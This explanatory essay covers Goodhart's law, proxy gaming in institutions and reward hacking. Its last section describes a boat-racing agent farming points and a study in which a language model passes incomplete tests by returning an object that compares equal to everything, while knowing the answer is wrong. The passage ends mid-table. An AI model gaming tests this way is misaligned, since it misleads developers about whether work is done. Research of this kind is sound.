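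A developer who limits the KL divergence assumes that a small change in policy can do little harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model produces answers with rewards above 1,000 with probability 1/1,000³, or one in a billion. If a new policy produces them once in 1,000 tries, they add at least 1 to the average reward, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If answers with rewards above a million start with probability 1/1,000,000³ and the new policy produces them once in a million tries, the gain is as large and the divergence is about 0.00003. Rare, greatly overrated answers can therefore raise the average reward by any amount while the KL divergence stays close to zero and the user gets no benefit.

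Actual reward models have shown little sign of this. Kwa and colleagues tested two on random text and chatbot-written text, and most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would earn extreme rewards. The best text they found, if used 1 percent of the time, would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Two models are a small sample, and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails, such as sales or clicks. Capping the reward would rule out the problem in its pure form.

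The more serious gap between theory and practice is that the proofs about selection assume the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption is probably false in practice. A grader is likely to make larger mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that does not assume independence.

### Why almost no proxy is safe to optimise without limit

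*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what it would take for a proxy to stay reliable under any amount of pressure. It calls a proxy unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy reward can never come with a decrease in the expected true reward. Two policies are enough to show that a proxy is hackable, if one has a higher expected proxy reward than the other but a lower expected true reward.

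"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer to have the two rooms cleaned. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because a higher score never means a worse result for the owner.

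This works only as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room some of the time. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, it earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time, it earns 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner. The proxy is now hackable, because a slightly lower proxy score can come with a much larger gain from rooms the proxy doesn't count.

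Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They call a proxy unhackable if it and the true reward never disagree about which of two policies is better. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and changing its action probabilities lets the agent vary those frequencies by any small amount. Two such sums can avoid disagreement only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy is either as good as the true reward or useless. The same is true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

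The theorem is less worrying in practice, because training doesn't visit every policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about behaviour that no training run would reach. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that, so the flaw hardly matters. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In the other four, the flawed proxy was good enough for the amount of optimisation applied.

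*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces worse true results than the base policy. Developers can hope to avoid this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves that under its assumptions the best policy for its corrected reward does no worse than the base policy.

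The looser definition misses some declines in the gold score. In the invented best-of-n curve, the gold score peaked at d = 2 and returned to its starting level at d = 4. A developer who stops at d = 3 has lost a quarter of the peak gain, but the looser definition doesn't count this as reward hacking because the model is still better than it was at the start.

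## Gaming in schools, hospitals, companies and public services

People who game a measure can still serve the goal better than they did before, just as a model trained on a flawed proxy can. Hospital managers who manipulate their waiting lists may also be treating more patients, so evidence of gaming isn't enough to show whether they are serving the goal less well.

Agents can game measures by moving results from one period to another, picking the cases most likely to make them look good, reporting things that never happened, producing things nobody wanted, or concentrating on cases close to a threshold. Few admit to gaming, so much of the evidence comes from the traces it leaves in the data.

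### Moving results in time

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied salespeople at a leading business software vendor. The vendor paid an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as a salesperson sold more within each period.

Suppose the commission rate is 5 percent on the first $1 million sold in a quarter and 15 percent on anything above that. A salesperson who closes a $1 million deal in each of two quarters earns $50,000 on each. If both deals close in the same quarter, the commission on the second is $150,000. The salesperson might therefore offer the second customer a 20 percent discount for signing early. The commission on that deal falls to $120,000, which is $70,000 more than the salesperson would earn by waiting. The company collects $200,000 less from the customer and pays $70,000 more in commission.

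Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, and that this cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. The customers and the sales were real, though. The estimate does not show how much the same salespeople would have sold under a flat commission, or whether the best of them would have stayed.

Agents sometimes respond to incentives by changing only how they report their results. In a US federal job-training programme in the 1980s and 1990s, training centres earned awards for results such as the share of trainees who had jobs when they left. Centres had some choice about when to record a trainee as having left. They could record those with jobs straight away and keep the others enrolled on paper in case they found work, or until a year when their results would do less harm to the centre's chance of an award.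 Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether this strategic reporting also diverted resources such as staff time, and concluded that it hurt the organisation's true goal.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a way to detect gaming that researchers can't observe directly. They estimate how closely a measure correlates with the true goal before and after the measure counts towards rewards. They infer gaming if the correlation falls, as it did in their data from a public organisation. The method uses Goodhart's law as a test, but it requires a separate measure of the goal. The correlation can also fall for reasons other than gaming. For example, if weak centres catch up with strong ones, the remaining differences may be mostly luck.

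### Choosing easy cases

An agent who is paid for successes can take on people who would have succeeded anyway, which in employment services is called cream skimming. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch providers as their contracts gradually moved from partly to entirely performance-based pay. The providers selected easier clients and gamed the contracts in other ways, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. Paying only for results seemed to get more of the readily employable clients into jobs, but the jobs didn't last any longer.

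Turning people away can do more harm in surgery. In 1989 New York State began producing public figures on deaths after coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that by 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country. They also cite research concluding that compulsory reporting gives surgeons and hospitals a reason to decline difficult cases. Better care and refused cases may both have lowered the death rate, but the figures can't show how much each contributed because they leave out patients whom every surgeon refuses.

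When surgeons' death rates are published, the temptation to avoid risky patients is strong because deaths are rare. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, put the death rate at about 2 percent. At that rate, a surgeon with 100 patients a year would expect two deaths, and a third would raise the published rate by half. They describe the evidence that surgeons avoid risky patients for this reason as anecdotal.

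### Changing the answers

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began attaching consequences to a multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached national norms in reading, and the district could eventually close it and replace the staff. Students in certain grades had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

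In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated how often teachers or administrators cheated, for example by altering answer sheets or giving students the answers. They had the answers that students in grades 3 to 7 gave to every test question between 1993 and 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating.

One sign is a large gain that disappears. If a teacher changes the answers, scores jump, but the students have learned nothing extra and tend to fall back the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

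score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and whose students rank 0.05 the next scores about 1.8. An excellent teacher's students might rank 0.95 and then 0.5, because they keep what they learned and then make normal progress, so their class would score about 1.15.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. The easiest way to cheat is to fill in the same answers to a run of consecutive questions for many students. Jacob and Levitt used each student's background and earlier and later scores to predict the likelihood of each answer. They then searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. Fifteen weak students all getting the last five questions right is much more suspicious than ten bright students all getting the first five right,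 since the first questions are usually easy. They also checked whether answers were unusually similar across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated on certain questions, and whether students got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Honest classes can have odd answers or large swings in their scores. But over most of the range, classes with odder answers were only slightly more likely to have large swings. Among the classes with the oddest answers, large swings suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classes to the suspicious ones and counted the excess as cheating. If the trend predicted large swings in 60 suspicious classes and 160 had them, they would estimate that 100 classes had cheated, without being able to identify which ones.

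Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in about 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year on at least one of the four tests. The true figure is probably higher. When they simulated crude cheating by correcting six answers for half a class, the method caught it less than 60 percent of the time. When they simulated a good teacher who achieved the same gain, it wrongly flagged the class only 2 percent of the time.

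In spring 2002 the district let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in points on the test's standard scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, original exam | Reading, retest | Maths, original exam | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
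| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average gain across the city was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. On the retest, the suspected classes' gains fell close to those averages, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept most or all of their advantage.

Cheating also responded to the incentives, rising after the reforms in classes with weak students, which had the most to lose, but not in average or strong classes. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the new rule on moving up a grade raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of only 1.1 percent. The district didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during the period, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

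Cheating on this scale has little effect on a citywide average. Jacob and Levitt's highest estimate for a single test is that cheating occurred in 2.1 percent of classrooms. If each of those classrooms inflated its reading gain by 16 points, as the suspected classes did in 2002, the city's average gain would rise by only about 0.3 points. So the reforms could have improved learning despite the cheating, and Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that similar policies do improve it. The damage to an individual classroom was much greater, because its score no longer showed whether its students needed help.

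### Accounts nobody asked for

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, for years promoted a goal of selling eight products to each household. It gave branch employees sales targets and tracked the number of products per household, which it also reported to investors. A customer who relies on one bank for several services is valuable to it, so the count was a reasonable proxy for a customer's value as long as customers chose the products themselves.

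The US Department of Justice settled criminal and civil investigations with Wells Fargo in 2020. It said that from 2002 to 2016, pressure to meet unrealistic goals led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products without consent or under false pretences. In practices known inside the bank as "gaming", employees forged signatures, moved customers' money into new accounts without permission, and changed contact details so that customers wouldn't find out.

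The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported in a September 2016 order that the bank's employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The figures are uncertain because they came from an analysis of how people had used the accounts, and some customers open an account and then ignore it. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to about 3.5 million. By the time of the order, the bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over such conduct.

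The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016, to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles, and $3 billion in the 2020 settlement. The Federal Reserve also barred it from growing from 2018 until 2025. The suspect accounts in the 2016 order had produced only about $2.4 million in fees, and an account that the customer doesn't know about brings almost none of the loyalty the bank was hoping for. The quotas presumably led to some genuine sales as well, but the official findings include no estimate of how many.

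### Cobras and rats

People can also make the physical thing that earns a reward. The usual example is the poorly documented story that people in Delhi farmed cobras to collect a bounty on them. The German economist Horst Siebert made it famous in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. The British did pay for dead snakes in India, but people who retell the story of the farms seldom cite any record from the time.

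The evidence for a similar scheme in Hanoi is much better. *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), by the historian Michael Vann, describes it using French colonial archives. The French had built sewers under the city, where rats flourished, and in 1902, fearing plague, they offered residents a bounty for each rat's tail. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Some catchers were apparently cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Inspectors also discovered people raising rats on the outskirts of the city, and the authorities ended the bounty. The records show that the gaming happened, but not what share of the tails came from farmed or released rats.

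### Working to a threshold

In Britain's National Health Service, ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls, known as category A, within eight minutes. England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland all adopted this target, at different times. Only England used it in public star ratings, which covered ambulance services from 2002. An English service that reached fewer than 65 percent of these calls in time got no stars. The government then named it as failing, and its chief executive risked losing the job.

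In 2000–01, 3 of England's 32 ambulance services met the target of reaching 75 percent of category A calls within eight minutes. In 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one service reached 75 percent of those within eight minutes throughout the period. Wales and Scotland remained below 60 percent for category A calls, and Northern Ireland reached 51 percent in 2005–06.

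Some of the English improvement was false. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Bevan and Hamblin describe how inspectors used the number of calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. Some services recorded far fewer than predicted, and the missing calls were recorded at or just below eight minutes instead. The inspectors concluded that staff at about a third of the services had "corrected" late arrivals. One service had a spike at every full minute, but its staff were only rounding the times they entered by hand.

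The inspectors estimated that rewriting response times improved a service's result by at most 6 percent, while performance had risen by up to 20 percent. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the gain was real. But the 6 percent covers only rewritten times. Services also decided which calls belonged in category A, and according to Bevan and Hood the share ranged from under 10 percent of emergency calls to over 50 percent. A service could improve its result by downgrading a call after arriving late. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but a later audit found that 6 of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, in some cases because they had changed a call's category afterwards.

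Response time was itself a proxy for survival. The government expected the target to save as many as 1,800 lives a year. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests, 6 percent of patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that arriving within five or eight minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 percent. The star ratings didn't measure survival, so they can't show how many lives the faster responses saved. Ambulance staff complained that a response counted as a failure if they reached the patient in 8.01 minutes, even if they saved them.

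England's hospitals had a similar threshold of four hours for a patient's stay in an emergency department. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood list the tricks that hospitals used. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance. Others kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies.

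Patient surveys provide a check on the official figures. In 2002–03, most hospitals officially saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been seen in that time. Two years later, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. Patients may misremember, but they had no stake in the ratings. Their answers suggest that hospitals overstated their performance, but that waits did get shorter.

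A target can save lives even when it distorts decisions. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the four-hour target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14 percent. It also led doctors to admit more people to hospital, often at considerable expense. The economists attribute the fall in deaths mainly to the shorter waits, although the evidence for this is less direct.

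### Real gains alongside gaming

The most careful test of English targets concerns waiting times for planned operations. From 2000 the government set a maximum wait, which it cut in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Scotland, whose health service had followed the same policies as England's until 1999, did not adopt it.

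Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in England and Scotland. Before the policy, the average English patient waited about 26 days longer than the average Scottish one. Afterwards the gap was about 14 days, and they estimate that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days. For the tenth of patients who waited longest, they estimate a cut of 55 days or more.

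Part of this gap closed because waits grew in Scotland, so the estimate assumes that English waits would have grown in the same way without the targets. That seems reasonable, because average waits in the two countries had followed similar trends before the policy, and waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such regime.

Propper and colleagues found little sign that English hospitals met their waiting-time targets by neglecting other patients. Planned admissions rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays didn't change measurably, and death rates fell or stayed the same. Waits didn't bunch just below the maximum either, perhaps because hospitals knew the limit would drop again the following year.

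Propper and colleagues did find one form of gaming. A hospital could suspend a patient who was not ready for surgery, which paused the count of their waiting time, or remove the patient from the list altogether. They measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless the hospital treated them within the next three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2 percent and removals by nearly 3 percent. The pressure also led hospitals to admit more patients for treatment.

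This makes sense if managers start with whatever is easiest. Suppose a hospital must treat 100 overdue patients by the end of March. Extra operating sessions might cover 90. By then the surgeons are exhausted and the theatres are full, so the manager suspends the last ten. The gaming comes on top of a real improvement. If suspending patients were easy and nobody checked, the manager might suspend all 100 and skip the extra sessions. The share of a reported gain that is real therefore depends partly on how hard the gain is to fake.

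Propper and colleagues suggest that the suspensions and removals were simply better list management, or too few to affect patients' health overall. They acknowledge that their quality measures were crude and covered only people whom hospitals treated, so the measures might miss someone wrongly removed from a list.

Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report on a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result.

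## When rewards and fines weaken other motives

Hospitals that gamed their targets still did more of what the ratings rewarded. But a reward or fine can also make people do less of what it was meant to encourage. One possible cause is crowding out, in which attaching a reward or penalty to something makes people less willing to do it for its own sake.

### The day-care fine

Private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. At the start of week 17, these centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The table gives the average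 number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness in the six centres rose for three or four weeks, levelled off at about twice its original rate, and stayed there after the fine ended. Most parents still came on time. With about 34 children per centre, late pick-ups rose from roughly one in 20 to one in 10.

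The fine was small. Parents paid 10 shekels whether they were ten minutes late or an hour late, when a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had happened as described. In remarks quoted on Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reran the experiment at ten centres for 18 weeks, and the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose while the fine was in place, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were already often late. The second study is useful support for the first, but it comes from the same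 two researchers.

Other tests have given different results. In an online survey using the day-care scenario, a fine made respondents less willing to be late, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. However, survey answers are weak evidence of how people actually behave.

In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents who picked up their children late between €1 and €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on their income. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups across the town's 32 centres fell from 159 a month to 96, about 40 percent. The 2012 figure of 159 is extrapolated from the 11 centres with complete records, and the study had no comparison group. But staff had less reason to record lateness before the fine, so the true fall may have been larger.

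The French fine was much harder to ignore. Two parents on the minimum wage would owe €12 for an hour's delay, more than either earned in an hour. The town had also consulted parents for a year, explained that staff had their own families to get home to, and reserved the right to exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, though one before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

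### A price in place of an obligation

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) ran an experiment to test for this effect. Participants accepted a contract to do some work and were paid in advance. Those who then failed to do the work kept the money, but left a partner with more to do. Some contracts also required them to pay the partner either a small or a proportionate sum. On average, participants did as much work under all of these contracts, but the payments had opposite effects on different people. Participants who cared about others did less when they could pay to get out of the work, while more selfish participants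 did more because breaking the contract now cost them money.

When the fine went to the experimenter, and so could not be seen as compensation, participants who cared about others became more likely to do the work. This result supports the price explanation, although the experiment doesn't exactly match the Haifa case, where the fine went to the centre's owner and not to the teacher who stayed late. The experiment also suggests that the same fine can help or harm depending on who faces it.

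### What a fine or a bonus reveals

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no sense of obligation. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess how the owner would respond. She might have excluded a child whose parents came late too often. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. This explains why lateness rose gradually, as parents tested how much they could get away with. It explains especially well why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because ending it did not make the owner seem any stricter. If the fine had only put a price on a favour, removing it might have restored the favour. To explain why it didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

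Rewards can also reveal what the principal knows. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models a principal who knows how unpleasant a task is and an agent who doesn't. Suppose a worker values finishing a task at 5 and puts the burden of the effort at 3 if the task is pleasant and 8 if it is unpleasant. The manager offers a bonus of 4 for unpleasant tasks only, and the worker knows this. If there is no offer, the worker infers that the task is pleasant and does it. A worker who is offered the bonus infers that the task is unpleasant but still does it, because 5 + 4 is more than 8. If the manager later asks for the same task without a bonus, the worker refuses, now knowing that it is unpleasant.

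This simplified example doesn't explain why a manager with an unpleasant task would offer a bonus at all, rather than let the worker assume the task is pleasant. In the full model, the worker also picks up hints about the task, perhaps from friends or from the first few days on the job. A manager who knows the task is unpleasant expects these hints to be discouraging, and offers a larger bonus to be safe. A larger bonus is therefore a sign that the manager doubts the worker will do the task willingly.

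In this model, a higher bonus still makes the agent more likely to work now, and the damage comes later. Because principals offer the largest bonuses to the people least likely to work, a simple comparison of people with large and small bonuses may make bonuses appear to reduce effort even when they raise it. The damage occurs only if the principal knows something that the agent doesn't, which is more plausible when the agent is a pupil starting a new subject than an experienced windshield installer.

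Real cases can fit more than one explanation. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in Swiss communities that the government was considering as sites for a nuclear waste repository. Support for the repository fell by half when the question included compensation. Residents may have thought the offer of money meant the repository was dangerous, or they may have been willing to accept it as a civic duty but not in exchange for money.

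### When payment spoils a good reputation

People also do good deeds partly to be seen doing them. When Switzerland introduced postal voting, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communities it fell. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) cite this case in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* and show how payment can weaken the same motive.

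In their model, a person's total motive is the sum of an intrinsic motive, pay and reputation. If effort e has a disutility of e²/2, as in the one-task model with c = 1, people supply effort equal to their total motive. Observers see the effort but not the reasons for it. They can put differences in effort down to generosity when no one is paid, but pay makes this less certain because some of those who contribute most may just want the money.

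Suppose that generosity and love of money vary equally and independently from person to person. At a pay rate of y, generosity then accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of the variation in effort, and the reputation to be gained from extra effort shrinks in proportion. With an average intrinsic motive of 1, an average value of 1 for each unit of money, and a reputation motive of 4 when there is no pay, average effort is

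e = 1 + y + 4/(1 + y²)

| Pay rate y | Intrinsic motive | Pay | Reputation | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Raising pay lowers effort when the loss of reputation outweighs the extra money. With these numbers, that happens between pay rates of about 0.13 and 1.6. Effort then rises again, returning to its unpaid level at a rate of about 3.7. If people cared nothing for reputation, the last term would disappear and every rise in pay would increase effort. The intrinsic motive is 1 in every row, so in this model payment can reduce good deeds without making anyone less generous. Bénabou and Tirole add that the observer can be the person's own later self, so the effect may also occur when nobody else is watching.

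Bénabou and Tirole apply their model to an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of women and 28 percent of men agreed. Offering about $7 cut the women's rate to 30 percent, but the rate was 53 percent when they could give the money to a charity. The men's rates were 37 percent with payment and 33 percent with the charity option, neither clearly different from their rate without payment. The model predicts the women's recovery, since giving the money away removes the suspicion of greed. But to explain the difference between the sexes, Bénabou and Tirole have to assume that women care more about appearing compassionate. The groups were also small, averaging about 40 people.

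### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Psychologists had studied how rewards affect motivation for decades before economists built these models. In a classic experiment, Edward Deci paid some college students to work on an interesting puzzle and gave others the same puzzle without pay. When the students were left alone afterwards, the unpaid ones spent more time on the puzzle than the paid ones did.

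By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments. In 1994 the psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined their results and concluded that the harm was limited and easy to avoid. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and found much more harm. Rewards for just working on a task reduced how much people later chose to do it in their free time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. An effect of 0.40 would put a typical rewarded participant at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. People's ratings of how interesting the task was fell less, by 0.15 when the reward was for working on it and 0.17 when it was for finishing it. Positive feedback, however, increased motivation.

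Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Cameron and Pierce replied with a new analysis and concluded that rewards do not generally harm motivation. They found that rewards increased later motivation for dull tasks and that praise increased it for interesting ones. But they also found that motivation fell when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting task and the reward depended only loosely on how well they did.

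The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Both find that praise helps, and that paying people just to take part in something they already enjoy can make them less likely to continue unpaid. They disagree mainly about how common that situation is and whether rewards for good performance have the same effect. Much paid work is not very interesting to begin with, which favours Cameron and Pierce's view of the workplace. Schools have more reason to worry about what pupils do once the rewards stop.

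Most of these experiments measured what people did after the reward had ended. An employer who keeps paying may care more about effort while the reward is in place. Piece rates raised that effort substantially at Safelite, but there is some evidence that small payments can reduce it. Gneezy and Rustichini gave people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised only the flat payment. The much larger key-pressing experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, however, found no such drop with a tiny payment.

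### Rewards for giving blood

Crowding out seems likely in blood donation, because donors help strangers and usually get nothing for it. In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors could reduce the supply of blood. A 1973 study by William Upton found that payment attracted new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

Larger field studies have found better results from rewards. The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim compared thousands of American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Gifts increased donations, and more valuable gifts increased them further, without raising the share of would-be donors who were ineligible. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have donated at a nearby drive that offered no gift, so a blood service that looked only at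 the drives with gifts would overestimate how much extra blood it collected.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that any reward for a good deed makes people do it less. They are compatible with the reputation model, in which rewards backfire only if people care enough about their image and the reward casts enough doubt on their motives. A gift at a blood drive may cast less doubt than a cash payment. The worry about cash from the Swedish study may be justified in some settings, but the better evidence on actual donations shows that rewards increase them.

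### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A reward can also change what people believe the goal is. Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for, as when a manager who wants satisfied customers comes to think of the satisfaction score as satisfaction itself.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied this in experiments where participants acted as managers pursuing a company's strategy. Participants tended to choose whatever improved the measure of the strategy, even when that choice worked against the strategy, and they did so more when their pay depended on the measure. The tendency continued after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when it cost participants money. This differs from deliberate gaming, because someone who no longer notices a gap between the measure and the goal will keep trying to improve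 the measure after the bonus has ended.

Paying participants on several measures of the same strategy, instead of one, weakened the effect. In a follow-up study, letting participants help select the strategy also weakened it, but only involving them in discussions about the strategy did not seem to help as much. The effect can also occur without pay. In later experiments by Tayler and other colleagues, managers began to treat a measure as the goal simply because they had been shown it.

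Tayler and Michael Harris argue that surrogation contributed to the Wells Fargo scandal, because the bank's management let the number of products per customer replace its strategy of building long-term relationships. This is plausible for executives who believed the number reflected strong relationships, but it poorly explains why employees forged signatures. They can hardly have thought that opening a secret account would strengthen a relationship with the customer.

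### How far this applies to AI systems

No study has shown that AI systems lose intrinsic motivation as people do. The explanations above assume an agent that feels an obligation, reads the principal's motives from an offer, or cares about its reputation. Reinforcement learning doesn't require any of these. If training on a reward makes a model less helpful in some respect, the simplest explanation is that the reward favoured other behaviour.

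The meaning of a rewarded act can still affect what a language model learns, because the model interprets its instructions. For example, a training prompt that presents cheating as acceptable can change what the model learns from being rewarded for cheating.

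## Reward hacking in AI systems

A model can learn to cheat during training if it tries a shortcut that the grader rewards, as in the earlier example of hard-coded answers. It might find the shortcut by chance or have learned it from its previous training on text. The habit can then spread to tasks where cheating was never rewarded.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. The reward was based only on points, so the agent's training included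 no signal that its designers wanted it to race.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

A language model usually has some idea of what a task is for, but it can still learn to cheat. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained open models, mainly one with 14 billion parameters, on programming problems. The reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed. The researchers left three loopholes in the testing software and kept a complete set of tests to check whether the programs really worked. They gave the model only the problem, without telling it about the tests or the loopholes.

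One loophole was that a Python program can define when its own objects count as equal to something else. If the task is to sort a list, the test checks whether the program's output equals the correctly sorted list, so a program can pass by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. The table shows the model's answers to one such problem as training went on.

| Training step | What the model submitted | Passed the training tests | Solved the task | Its own view of the answer |
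|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A program that sorts | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 40 | An object equal to everything | Yes | No | Correct |
| 80 | An object equal to everything | Yes | No | Unsure |
| 140 | An object equal to everything | Yes | No | Wrong, but the tests will accept it |

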